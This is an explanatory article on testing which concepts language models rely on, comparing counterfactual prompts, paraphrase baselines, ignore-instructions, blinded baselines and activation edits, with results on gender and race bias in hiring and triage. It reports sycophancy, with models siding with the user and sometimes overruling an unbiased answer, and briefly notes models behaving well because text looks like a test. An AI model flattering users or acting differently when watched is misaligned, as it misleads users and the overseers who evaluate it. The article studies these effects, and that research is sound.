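# How to test which concepts a language model uses: prompts compared with edits to its internal activations

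## What does it mean for a language model to use a concept?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates how likely each word or word fragment it knows is to come next. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do tools that sort job applications or summarise medical notes. People who rely on the answers often want to know what an answer depended on, such as whether a hiring recommendation depended on the candidate's gender, or whether a model behaved well because the text in front of it looked like a test. Gender and "this is a test" are both concepts in the sense common in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified again in different contexts. A concept matters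 for an answer if it could affect that answer.

A language model can talk about a concept, or carry information about it, without the concept changing its answer. This makes it hard to find out whether a concept affected a particular answer.

### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the vector at "she" can take in information from "nurse" earlier in the sentence. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that the vectors at later tokens never influence those at earlier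 ones.

Neither kind of component overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. Components only add to it, so at any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything components have added so far. Later components take that sum as input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

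A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, including the residual stream. Unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed after training, activations change with the text, so they are the place to look for how the model represents a particular résumé or question.

### Directions and probes

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning, because individual neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers look at directions instead. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. If the points for texts about women tend to lie further along some line through that space than the points for texts about men, that line is a concept direction for gender. The position of a new text along the line roughly measures how strongly the activations express the concept.

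The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions in their activations. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. It works for many concepts, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. Finding one direction that works for a concept also doesn't rule out others. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

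Researchers test whether a model's activations contain a concept by training a probe, a small classifier. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the method: researchers run the model on texts with known labels, save the activations from some layer, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations carry information about the label, in the technical sense that knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label.

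A probe may perform well without detecting the concept it was trained to find. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's LLaMA model. The probes did well on statements without negations, but some did worse than chance on statements with them. They had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training examples, rather than truth itself.

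### Four claims about one candidate

In an invented example, a logistics firm gives a model a job advert for a warehouse manager and a one-page résumé, and asks whether to interview the candidate, Yes or No. The name on the résumé is Margaret Hill, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62. At least four different findings might lead someone to say that the model used the candidate's gender.

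When the firm asks for reasons, the model might mention gender by writing that it assessed the application "without regard to gender". But it might write the same about a résumé headed "Candidate 4471" that gives no clue to the candidate's gender, because hiring documents often contain such disclaimers. No probe could then read the candidate's gender from the activations. A probe could detect that the topic of gender had come up, but that is a different concept.

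With "Margaret" at the top of the page, a probe may well be able to read the candidate's gender from the model's activations, because models learn by predicting the next token in all kinds of text, and the choice between "she" and "he" often depends on gender. Yet the firm might change Margaret to Jason and get 0.62 again, which would mean that the information was present but the verdict did not depend on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found a real case of this in BERT, an earlier language model, where probes easily read the boundaries of phrases but removing that information hardly affected word prediction. A probe may also extract information that the model's later layers cannot, if it is a more powerful classifier than those layers.

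Now suppose that Jason gets 0.70. The answer changes when the text about gender changes, but Margaret and Jason differ in more than gender. In much of the English-speaking world, the name Margaret suggests an older person than Jessica does. If the firm tries "Jessica Hill" and also gets 0.70, the better explanation is that the model responded to implied age, and it may not have used gender at all.

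Yetman uses an analogy to illustrate this gap between behaviour and what produces it. Maha, driving home, has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken, and she arrives home with them. She may have had a map, but she could also have tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. More trips from more starting points would narrow the possible explanations, much as "Jessica" did, though Yetman thinks behaviour alone never settles which one is correct.

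The remaining claim is that the answer depends causally on the model's internal representation of the candidate's gender, and only this counts as using the concept. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives a testable version. A system uses the information that its activations carry about a property if its output gets worse when we reduce that information and leave the activations otherwise unchanged. A hiring verdict often has no agreed right answer, so here we test whether the output changes instead of whether it gets worse. The firm would leave "Margaret Hill" in the text, edit the activations so that they represent a man with the same age, experience and other attributes, and check whether the output changes from 0.62.

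Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Yetman describes, found that a probe could read from its activations which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. They then added a vector to the residual stream that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions shifted to moves that fitted the altered board. This showed that the predictions depended on the board information in the activations, whereas the probe alone had shown only that the information could be read.

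If a model uses a concept, the other three claims don't necessarily follow. A model can use gender to reach its verdict but cite only forklift certificates in its explanation. Changing the text can also fail to reveal that the model uses a concept. Suppose Margaret's résumé says she was captain of a women's rowing team for a season. If we change only her name, that line remains, so the activations may still represent a woman and the verdict may not change, even though editing the representation itself would change it.

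### Two ways to measure an effect

Behind these cases are two causal quantities. Write x for the original text, x′ for the changed text, and y(x) for the output, here the probability of "Yes". Write z for whichever activations one has chosen to edit, and y(x, z ← v) for the output when the text is x but the experimenter forces z to take the value v. Then:

text effect = y(x′) − y(x)

edit effect = y(x, z ← v) − y(x)

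Now suppose the invented model does use gender a little. Changing Margaret to Jason in the prompt raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.62 to 0.70, a text effect of 0.08. If we leave Margaret in the prompt but set the gender representation to the value it has for Jason, the probability rises from 0.62 to 0.65, an edit effect of 0.03.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured both quantities in real models. They borrowed the method from medicine, where a drug may affect a patient directly and also indirectly, by causing a headache that leads the patient to take aspirin. For the text "The nurse said that", one of their models gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. Because the ratios varied widely between sentences, they measured effects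 as proportional changes, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. This is the total effect, their version of the text effect. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text and set one internal component, such as a neuron, to the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the text and held the component at its old value.

The two quantities differ partly because a change to the text rarely changes only one thing. Replacing "Margaret" with "Jason" also changes the implied age. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender but also removes the occupation, so some of the 92.6 may not be due to gender. The effect of changing the text includes all of these differences, while an edit to the activations that changes only gender leaves out the others.

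Another reason is that a change to the text can affect the output without passing through the edited activations, z. Suppose an experimenter replaces the entire residual stream at some layer, at every token, with what the changed text produces there. If the texts have equal length, the edit effect then equals the text effect, since later layers have nothing else to compute from. But this is equivalent to giving the model the new text, so the experimenter learns nothing about gender in particular. Restricting z to a few neurons or one direction makes the edit more specific but leaves more paths around it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which defines the same quantities within a more general theory, uses the term "complete mediation" only when the whole effect of the input passes through the chosen variables.

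Researchers can measure how narrow z can be while still capturing most of the effect. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" in sentences and found that intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them. They also found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because this isn't guaranteed in a network with so many non-linear steps.

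Because models can be redundant, an edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. In Yetman's example, a grease fire and a lightning strike hit a house at once, and preventing either one would not save it. Similarly, a model may have two representations that are each enough to produce the answer, so editing only one appears to do nothing. Later components can also compensate for an edit to an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* therefore separates an edit's effect through the direct path to the output from its effect once the rest of the network has responded.

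An edit can also change properties other than the intended one, because one activation vector may carry information about several. For example, an edit to gender might also change the information about seniority. Harding therefore requires an edit to leave the activations "otherwise unchanged", which is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy in practice.

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept in four main ways. Three are prompt-level tests, which change only the text the model receives and so work even on models whose internals outsiders cannot access. In the first, researchers give the model copies of a prompt that differ in a single factor and compare the answers. In the second, they leave the factor in the prompt, instruct the model to ignore it, and check whether the answer matches the one it gives when the factor is absent. In the third, they ask the model what mattered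 and compare its report with its behaviour. The fourth test, the activation edit, leaves the prompt unchanged and changes the model's activations while it runs.

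## Can changing the text show which concept matters?

Counterfactual prompting compares a model's answers to prompts that differ in a single factor. For example, if two résumés are identical except for the name, and the model recommends interviewing Jason but not Margaret, a difference in listed qualifications can't explain the result.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, applied the method to emergency triage for children, where staff rate each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). They tested ten openly available models in these steps:

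1. Give the model a description of a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and record its rating.
2. Add one phrase to the description, for example that the patient has no health insurance.
3. Ask for a rating again, with the same instructions and with random sampling switched off.
4. Subtract the old rating from the new one. A positive number means that the model now treats the patient as less urgent.
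5. Repeat this for many patients and phrases, and count how often the rating changes.

Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, changed its rating in 16.02% of comparisons, despite an instruction in the prompt to disregard such details. A copy that Aljohani and colleagues trained further on triage cases changed its rating in only 5.27%. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently more stable.

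These figures show that the ratings depended on the added text, but not which concept in it was responsible. In one phrase, the patient had come by ambulance and the crew had notified the hospital in advance. Crews tend to do that for very ill patients, so a model could reasonably infer that this patient was sicker than the description suggested. The rating would then depend on the severity of the illness rather than the means of transport. It could also change simply because the prompt had an extra line.

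### Changing one fact can change others

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show how much a model can infer from a single changed detail. They wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for shoppers in a pricing experiment. They varied the prices of 40 supermarket products in eleven steps, from zero to twice the normal price. At each price, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 50 times whether it would buy the product. They also ran a similar survey with about 1,000 people in the United States.

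People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases increased at first and then decreased. The model's pattern remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

They also asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and even gave the product more days until it expired. Some of these associations make sense in everyday data, because a shop that charges a lot for one drink usually charges a lot for the others, but the experiment was meant to change only one price.

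Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, express the problem as a formula. Write a for the factor under test, here the price, and x for the background that the prompt leaves unstated. Then:

average answer at a = sum over all x of (average answer at a and x) × P(x given a)

In a randomised trial with people, the price a researcher picks (a) doesn't change who the participants are or where they shop (x), so P(x given a) is the same for every a. In a language model, P(x given a) can vary with a.

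An invented example shows how this could produce the model's strange demand curve. Suppose a simulated shopper in an ordinary shop buys a pack of cola with probability 0.6 at $5 and 0.3 at $8. In an expensive shop, where the alternatives cost more, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. In both shops the higher price reduces purchases. Now suppose that at $5 the model gives the expensive shop a probability of 0.1, but at $8 it gives it 0.8:

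at $5: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

at $8: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

Purchases appear to rise with the price. If the model had kept the probability of the expensive shop at 0.1, the second figure would have been 0.35.

The same thing can happen in a hiring test, where changing the college name on a résumé may change what the model infers about the candidate's race. How the model reaches such an inference determines whether it spoils the test. If a model infers from a candidate's gender that she has probably taken career breaks, and rates her lower for that, its verdict depends on its representation of gender. But the verdict may not depend on gender at all if the model responds only to the age her name suggests. Changing the text could have the same effect on the verdict in both cases.

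### Stating the background or stating the experiment

One remedy is to write the missing background into the prompt. Gui and Toubia gave the model demographic details of the simulated customers, which brought its demand curve closer to the human one but did not fully correct it. They then fixed the price of a competing drink at $8.26, the normal price of the Coca-Cola under test. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't behave like this, since many never look at the competing price. Mentioning that price in the prompt made it more important than it would normally be.

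Adding more detail can therefore make the simulation worse. In another test, Gui and Toubia compared the model's purchase probabilities with those of real consumers. With 14 demographic details in the prompt, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money cut it to 0.097. But as they added financial literacy, attitudes to the environment and other traits, the error rose back to about 0.2. Lin and colleagues likewise found that background details helped when directly relevant to the experiment, while less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes increased the bias.

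Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. They call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions that have different correct answers. For example, "The product is priced at $8" could mean that a shop happens to charge $8 or that a researcher has set the price at $8. In the notation of causal inference, the probability that a customer buys is P(purchase | price) in the first case and P(purchase | do(price)) in the second, where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed. A model that receives the same prompt for both questions will answer them the same way, so it must get at least one wrong, however capable it is.

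Their remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. The revised prompt told the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error for every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still a large error for a probability. The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behavior, which may account for some of the improvement.

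However, describing an experiment to a model may change the process the researcher wants to study, as Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. This matters even more in a test for bias. An employer who uses a model to screen applicants doesn't tell it that someone assigned the names at random, so a model that has been told this may answer differently than it would for real applicants.

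Researchers can at least check for unwanted inferences. Lin and colleagues propose asking the model about something that the change should not affect, which they call a negative control outcome. In the hiring example, the firm could ask the model to guess whether the candidate is over fifty. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for Margaret and 0.4 for Jason. The total variation distance adds up the differences across all possible answers and halves the sum:

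½ × (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3

A distance near zero would mean that the two names suggest about the same age. A distance of 0.3 indicates that the comparison involves age as well as gender, but it doesn't show that age affected the verdict. The check also covers only the attributes that someone thought to ask about.

### Every edit also changes the wording

Even if a firm found a male name that suggested exactly the same age, class and background as Margaret, the two prompts would still contain different words, and language models can react strongly to wording. Lin's review describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg relabelled the options in a set of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of the models' preferences. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues asked models to divide a sum between themselves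 and another participant. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt stated the amount in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", though both mean the same currency.

In causal inference, treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same effect. A drug trial can count red and white pills as one treatment if the colour of the coating doesn't affect patients. A prompt can indicate that a patient is a woman with the word "female", pronouns or a name. If the model responds differently to these versions, gender has no single effect on its output.

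Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this assumption fails for counterfactual prompts. An edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the concept and the words that express it. In principle, researchers could define the edit so precisely that only one version exists, or try many versions and show that they all have the same effect. Einwiller and colleagues did something like the second when they wrote ten neutral versions of their instructions and ran each ten times. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much the model's answers change when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and use that as a baseline.

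### Comparing a gender swap with a paraphrase

They first tried this on 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, after removing those in which the patient's gender was medically relevant. In one version of each question, they swapped all the gendered words. In another, they kept the gender the same and had a language model reword one randomly chosen sentence. They then gave all the versions to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

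The gender swap changed the model's answer in 14.9% of questions (about 137), and the paraphrase changed it in 14.1% (about 130). If the two kinds of edit had equal effects, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time. Without the paraphrase for comparison, someone might have concluded from the 14.9% that the model was strongly biased.

By contrast, a related model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer in 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases, a statistically significant difference. So the larger model did respond to the gender swap beyond its general sensitivity to wording, but only by 1.4 percentage points.

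Comparing an edit with a paraphrase is fair only if both change a similar amount of text. When Yang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. They therefore counted the tokens that each edit changed, asked the paraphrasing model to change the same share, and gave it up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. For one patient with aching arms, the gender swap changed one token out of 58. The matched paraphrase also changed one, describing the ache as "fairly" rather than "somewhat" intense.

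### Small shifts in probability

A flip rate counts only the cases where the model's preferred answer changes, so it misses smaller shifts. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, but its answer is still "yes". They measured such shifts using distances between two sets of probabilities, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones.

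To compute it for this example, take the midpoint of the two sets, which is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no". Then measure how far each set lies from the midpoint, using logarithms to base 2:

original: 0.95 × log(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.024

edited: 0.85 × log(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 × log(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.018

The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.021. Suppose a matched paraphrase of the same prompt lowers the probability of "yes" only to 0.90. The same calculation gives about 0.007. Neither edit flipped the answer, but the divergence was larger for the gender swap, by 0.021 − 0.007 = 0.014. Yang and colleagues computed this difference for every prompt and tested whether its average was above zero.

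In their simulations, this approach detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. But it requires the model's next-token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their closed models, and it doesn't suit long, open-ended answers.

### Earlier findings of bias

Some published results look different when compared with the baseline. MedPerturb is a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators reported that changes to gender and style affected language models more than they affected human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. They made four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. For each edit, the models answered three yes-or-no questions about treatment. With five measures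 of the change, this made 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 tests.

Only 5 of the 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, after a correction for the number of tests. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit exceeded the baseline on any question. The results for colourful language need some caution, because these edits sometimes rewrote so much of the text that no paraphrase could match them, which left the baseline too low. This problem hardly affected the gender edits, for which 196 of 200 paraphrases came within the tolerance.

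An edit to the text can change a model's answers more than asking the same question again does, yet no more than a paraphrase does. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt and found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated sampling produced, including two gender swaps on the larger model. But 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

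Yang and colleagues then used Q-Pain, a set of 50 medical cases that its creators had used to study racial bias in decisions about pain relief. They tested GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, by comparing eight groups of patients, defined by race and gender, in 28 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly, and in four of those a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This weakens the case for racial bias, but the paraphrases may still have had a smaller effect than the change of race, since two significant effects can differ in size. The researchers got stronger evidence by measuring directly whether changing the patient's race shifted the answers in a particular direction relative to a matched paraphrase. This test showed no significant racial bias in GPT-2 Large or in two newer Qwen models.

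Yang and colleagues also checked that the method could detect an effect by trying it on a question where the concept obviously matters. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the Llama models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline.

### Shifts in a consistent direction

Two edits can change a model's answers by the same amount, but only one may change them in a consistent direction. Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" lowers a candidate's score by half a point on every résumé, while paraphrasing raises it by half a point on some and lowers it by half a point on others. A test that compares only the average size of the changes would miss that the gender swap disadvantages women every time, while the effects of the paraphrases cancel out.

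Yang and colleagues looked for a consistent direction in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked two Qwen3 models which occupation each person had. They measured the answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". For each biography they subtracted the log-odds for the paraphrase from the log-odds for the gender-swapped version, and fitted this equation:

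difference = β × d + error

Here d is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The coefficient β is the average shift towards "professor" when the person becomes a woman. It was about −0.5 for both models, and chance could not plausibly explain it.

If the model was undecided about a biography, a shift of −0.5 in log-odds would lower the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to about 0.38. But the models were seldom undecided. Their log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 points between biographies, so a shift of half a point rarely changed an answer. The share of answers that flipped was less than one percentage point higher with the gender swap than with the paraphrase. An audit based on flip rates could easily have dismissed a small bias that consistently ran in one direction.

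Yang and colleagues also used DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. When they changed the person from white to Black, the log-odds of "yes" in the larger Llama model rose by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age they tried had a larger effect than the paraphrase baseline. But these tests compared only how much the answers changed, so they don't show whether changing race moved the answers in one direction more consistently than paraphrasing did.

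### What the baseline leaves unsettled

A paraphrase baseline can't correct for what else the model infers from an edit, because a paraphrase keeps the prompt's meaning. Rewording Margaret's résumé doesn't change how old she seems, but changing her name to Jason might. If the name change has a larger effect than the paraphrase, the difference could still be due to age. The baseline complements checks such as asking the model to guess the candidate's age, but can't replace them.

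Even with a good baseline, the result applies to the particular texts tested. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure an average effect over the versions they used, not the effect of the concept itself. In Bias-in-Bios, they found that gendered words shifted the model's answers in a consistent direction. The model might represent the person's gender and rely on it, or it might link "she" to "nurse" without representing gender. Other ways of indicating gender might have a larger effect, or none.

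A model may still use a concept whose measured effect does not exceed the baseline. Equal flip rates can have different causes. In MedQA, the gender swaps may have changed some answers because of gender, while the paraphrases may have changed others because a reworded symptom sounded more serious. Yang and colleagues point out that any rewording of a medical case may shift its emphasis slightly. If it does, the baseline includes real changes in meaning, and the concept needs a larger effect to exceed it. MedPerturb has only 100 cases and DiscrimEval only 70 scenarios, so tests on them could also miss a modest effect.

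## Does a model that is told to ignore something ignore it?

A researcher can also leave a concept in the prompt and tell the model to ignore it. In the hiring example, the firm keeps "Margaret Hill" at the top of the résumé and adds the line "Ignore the candidate's gender". The result depends both on whether the model was using gender and on whether it can follow the instruction.

Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.62 both with and without the instruction to ignore gender. The model may never have used gender, or it may have used gender both times because the instruction had no effect. If the instruction raises the probability, the model may have stopped using gender, but the instruction may also have changed the answer in some other way. For example, the model might take a line about gender as a sign that someone is checking the decision for fairness, and recommend more interviews for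 everyone.

To tell these explanations apart, the firm needs the blinded baseline, which is the model's answer when the candidate's gender was never in the prompt. It deletes the name and every other clue to gender, writes "Candidate 4471" instead, and asks the question in a new conversation. A full comparison also adds the instruction to the blinded résumé. With invented figures, the probability of "Yes" might be:

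| Résumé | No instruction | "Ignore the candidate's gender" |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Hill | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Candidate 4471 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The instruction raised the probability by 0.12 for both Margaret and the anonymous candidate, so Margaret is still 0.04 behind. It changed the answers but did not make the model ignore gender. Someone who saw only the top row might wrongly conclude that gender had lowered Margaret's chances and no longer did.

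### Distance from the blinded answer

Such instructions seemed to work well in early tests. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built DiscrimEval, the set of decision scenarios that Yang and colleagues used, to look for discrimination in their Claude 2.0 model. The model favoured some groups and disadvantaged others in some settings, and carefully worded prompts greatly reduced both effects. Such prompts worked less well in later tests with realistic hiring materials.

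A smaller gap between groups doesn't show that the model gave the answer it would have given without knowing a person's race or gender. In January 2026, two researchers checked this directly by comparing the model's answers with a blinded baseline.

The researchers first had to repair the dataset. A language model had written the versions of each scenario separately, so they differed in more than race and gender. One scenario about military recruits described 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men as "young", but white and Native American men of the same age as "not young". When the researchers took out the words for race, 91% of the groups of prompts that should have become identical did not. They dropped five faulty scenarios, including two in which "yes" was the worse outcome for the person, and turned the other 65 into templates with blanks for race, gender and pronouns. They filled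 in the blanks to make eight versions of each scenario, or 520 prompts, and left out race and gender to make the blinded version.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each prompt they subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", which gives the log-odds of "yes". Then they measured how far this was from the blinded answer:

distance = |log-odds for the full prompt − log-odds for the blinded prompt|

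GPT-4.1's probabilities varied between identical requests, so they averaged 50 requests for each prompt.

One instruction told the model to ignore all gender and race information. Another asked what its decision would have been if it hadn't known the person's gender or race. A longer prompt, which the table calls "redaction in context", showed the model the original scenario and asked it to rewrite the text without race and gender. The researchers supplied the correct rewrite as if the model had produced it, then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. The average distances were:

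| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Ignore" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Redaction in context | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three prompts moved the answers further from the blinded baseline. If the blinded probability of "yes" were 0.50, an upward shift of 1.34 in log-odds would raise it to 0.79, and a shift of 5.46 would raise it to 0.996.

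Redaction in context may have done so badly because the original scenario was still in the conversation, where the model's attention heads could draw on it, unlike in the blinded model's case. This was so even though a clean version came right before the question.

Bias between groups can fall even while this distance grows. Suppose the blinded log-odds for a scholarship are 2, a probability of about 0.88. Without an instruction, the model gives 3 for a Black woman and 1.5 for a white man, a gap of 1.5 and an average distance from the baseline of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Now suppose that with the instruction, the model gives −3 for both, a probability of about 0.05. The average distance has grown to 5, but the instruction would pass an audit that compared only the groups, because the gap between them is gone.

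The distances don't show why the answers moved. "If you didn't know" turns a plain question into a hypothetical one, and for Qwen the researchers also began the model's reply with matching words. Either change might shift the answer regardless of race and gender. Adding the same instructions to the blinded prompts would have measured this, but the experiment's appendix on prompts lists no such control. The results show that the instructions failed to reproduce the blinded answer, but not that the answers depended more on race or gender than before.

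Another possible reason is that models are poor at predicting what they would answer with less information. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gave models an image and a text, asked what they would answer without one of the two, and then withheld that input. Across several wordings of the question, the answers changed more than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, and less in only 4. The predictions also depended heavily on wording. The original question reminded models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that reminder raised the median predicted change on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%.

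### Siding with the user

The researchers who tested race and gender also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, with a full account from each person. In the prompt, they labelled one account as the user's and asked the model whether it would side with the user or the other person. They then swapped the labels, and also varied which account came first.

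Making a person the user shifted the log-odds in their favour by an average of 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Even the smaller shift would raise a probability from about 1% to 99%.

This comparison controls for the instruction's wording. Both versions of a dispute contain the same instruction, so if its wording makes the model favour one roommate's position in general, that effect cancels out, leaving the effect of who the user is.

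Qwen's average shift stayed above 11 whether the researchers told it not to be sycophantic, to ignore which person was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions. But when the researchers told it not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor", it shifted by 5.94 in the opposite direction and tended to side against the user, so its answers still depended on who the user was.

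An instruction could also produce an average shift of zero without making the model ignore the user's identity. If the model sided with the user too often in some disputes and against the user too often in others, the effects would cancel. GPT-4.1 leaned in both directions to some extent even without an instruction, so the researchers looked at individual disputes as well as averages.

### Asking a blinded copy

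Since the models couldn't reproduce their blinded answers when told to, the researchers let them look the answers up. They gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which sees nothing of the current conversation. In the main test, the researchers wrote the blinded prompt themselves and presented the copy's answer as the tool's result. They calculated the final probability of "yes" as:

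P(yes) = P(copy answers yes) × P(yes given the copy's yes) + P(copy answers no) × P(yes given the copy's no)

Suppose the copy answers "yes" with probability 0.80. If the model follows a "yes" 95% of the time and overrules a "no" 10% of the time, it answers "yes" with probability 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78, close to the blinded answer.

In the race and gender scenarios, both models usually accepted the copy's answer. They ended up closer to the blinded baseline than they had been with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage or disadvantage.

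Some bias remained in the disputes. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The researchers concluded that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased answer and overruled it. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model that simply combined the copy's answer with its own bias towards the user would produce the same pattern.

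When the models could choose whether to use the tool in the disputes, Qwen almost never did. GPT-4.1 used it between about 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the instruction. When the models did use it, they often gave the copy too little information. The good results therefore depended on a person writing the blinded prompt.

### An instruction and a deletion in triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, compared an instruction with a deletion in emergency triage, using the same urgency scale as Aljohani and colleagues. They made 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions from hospital records, in which only the patient's gender and an invented first name differed. One prompt told the model not to let demographics influence its judgement. Another contained no such instruction, but left out the patient's name, age and gender and changed the pronouns to "they". The table gives the share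 of pairs in which the two patients got different ratings:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% |

In the last column, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical after the deletion, so any difference in their ratings should come from the model answering the same text differently. This can happen even with random sampling switched off. It was rare for Gemini. When Young and Matthews ran 500 descriptions through the model twice, 0.4% of the ratings changed, about the same as the 0.5% after deletion. But Nemotron's ratings were so unstable that we can learn almost nothing about gender from its flip rate.

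DeepSeek's flip rate was also about the same with and without the patient's gender, but the direction of the flips changed. With no instruction, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. After the deletion the ratio was 1.00, as expected from random variation. With the instruction it was 2.12. So DeepSeek's ratings depended on the demographic details, and telling it to disregard them made almost no difference. The instruction did seem to help with Gemini, whose ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10.

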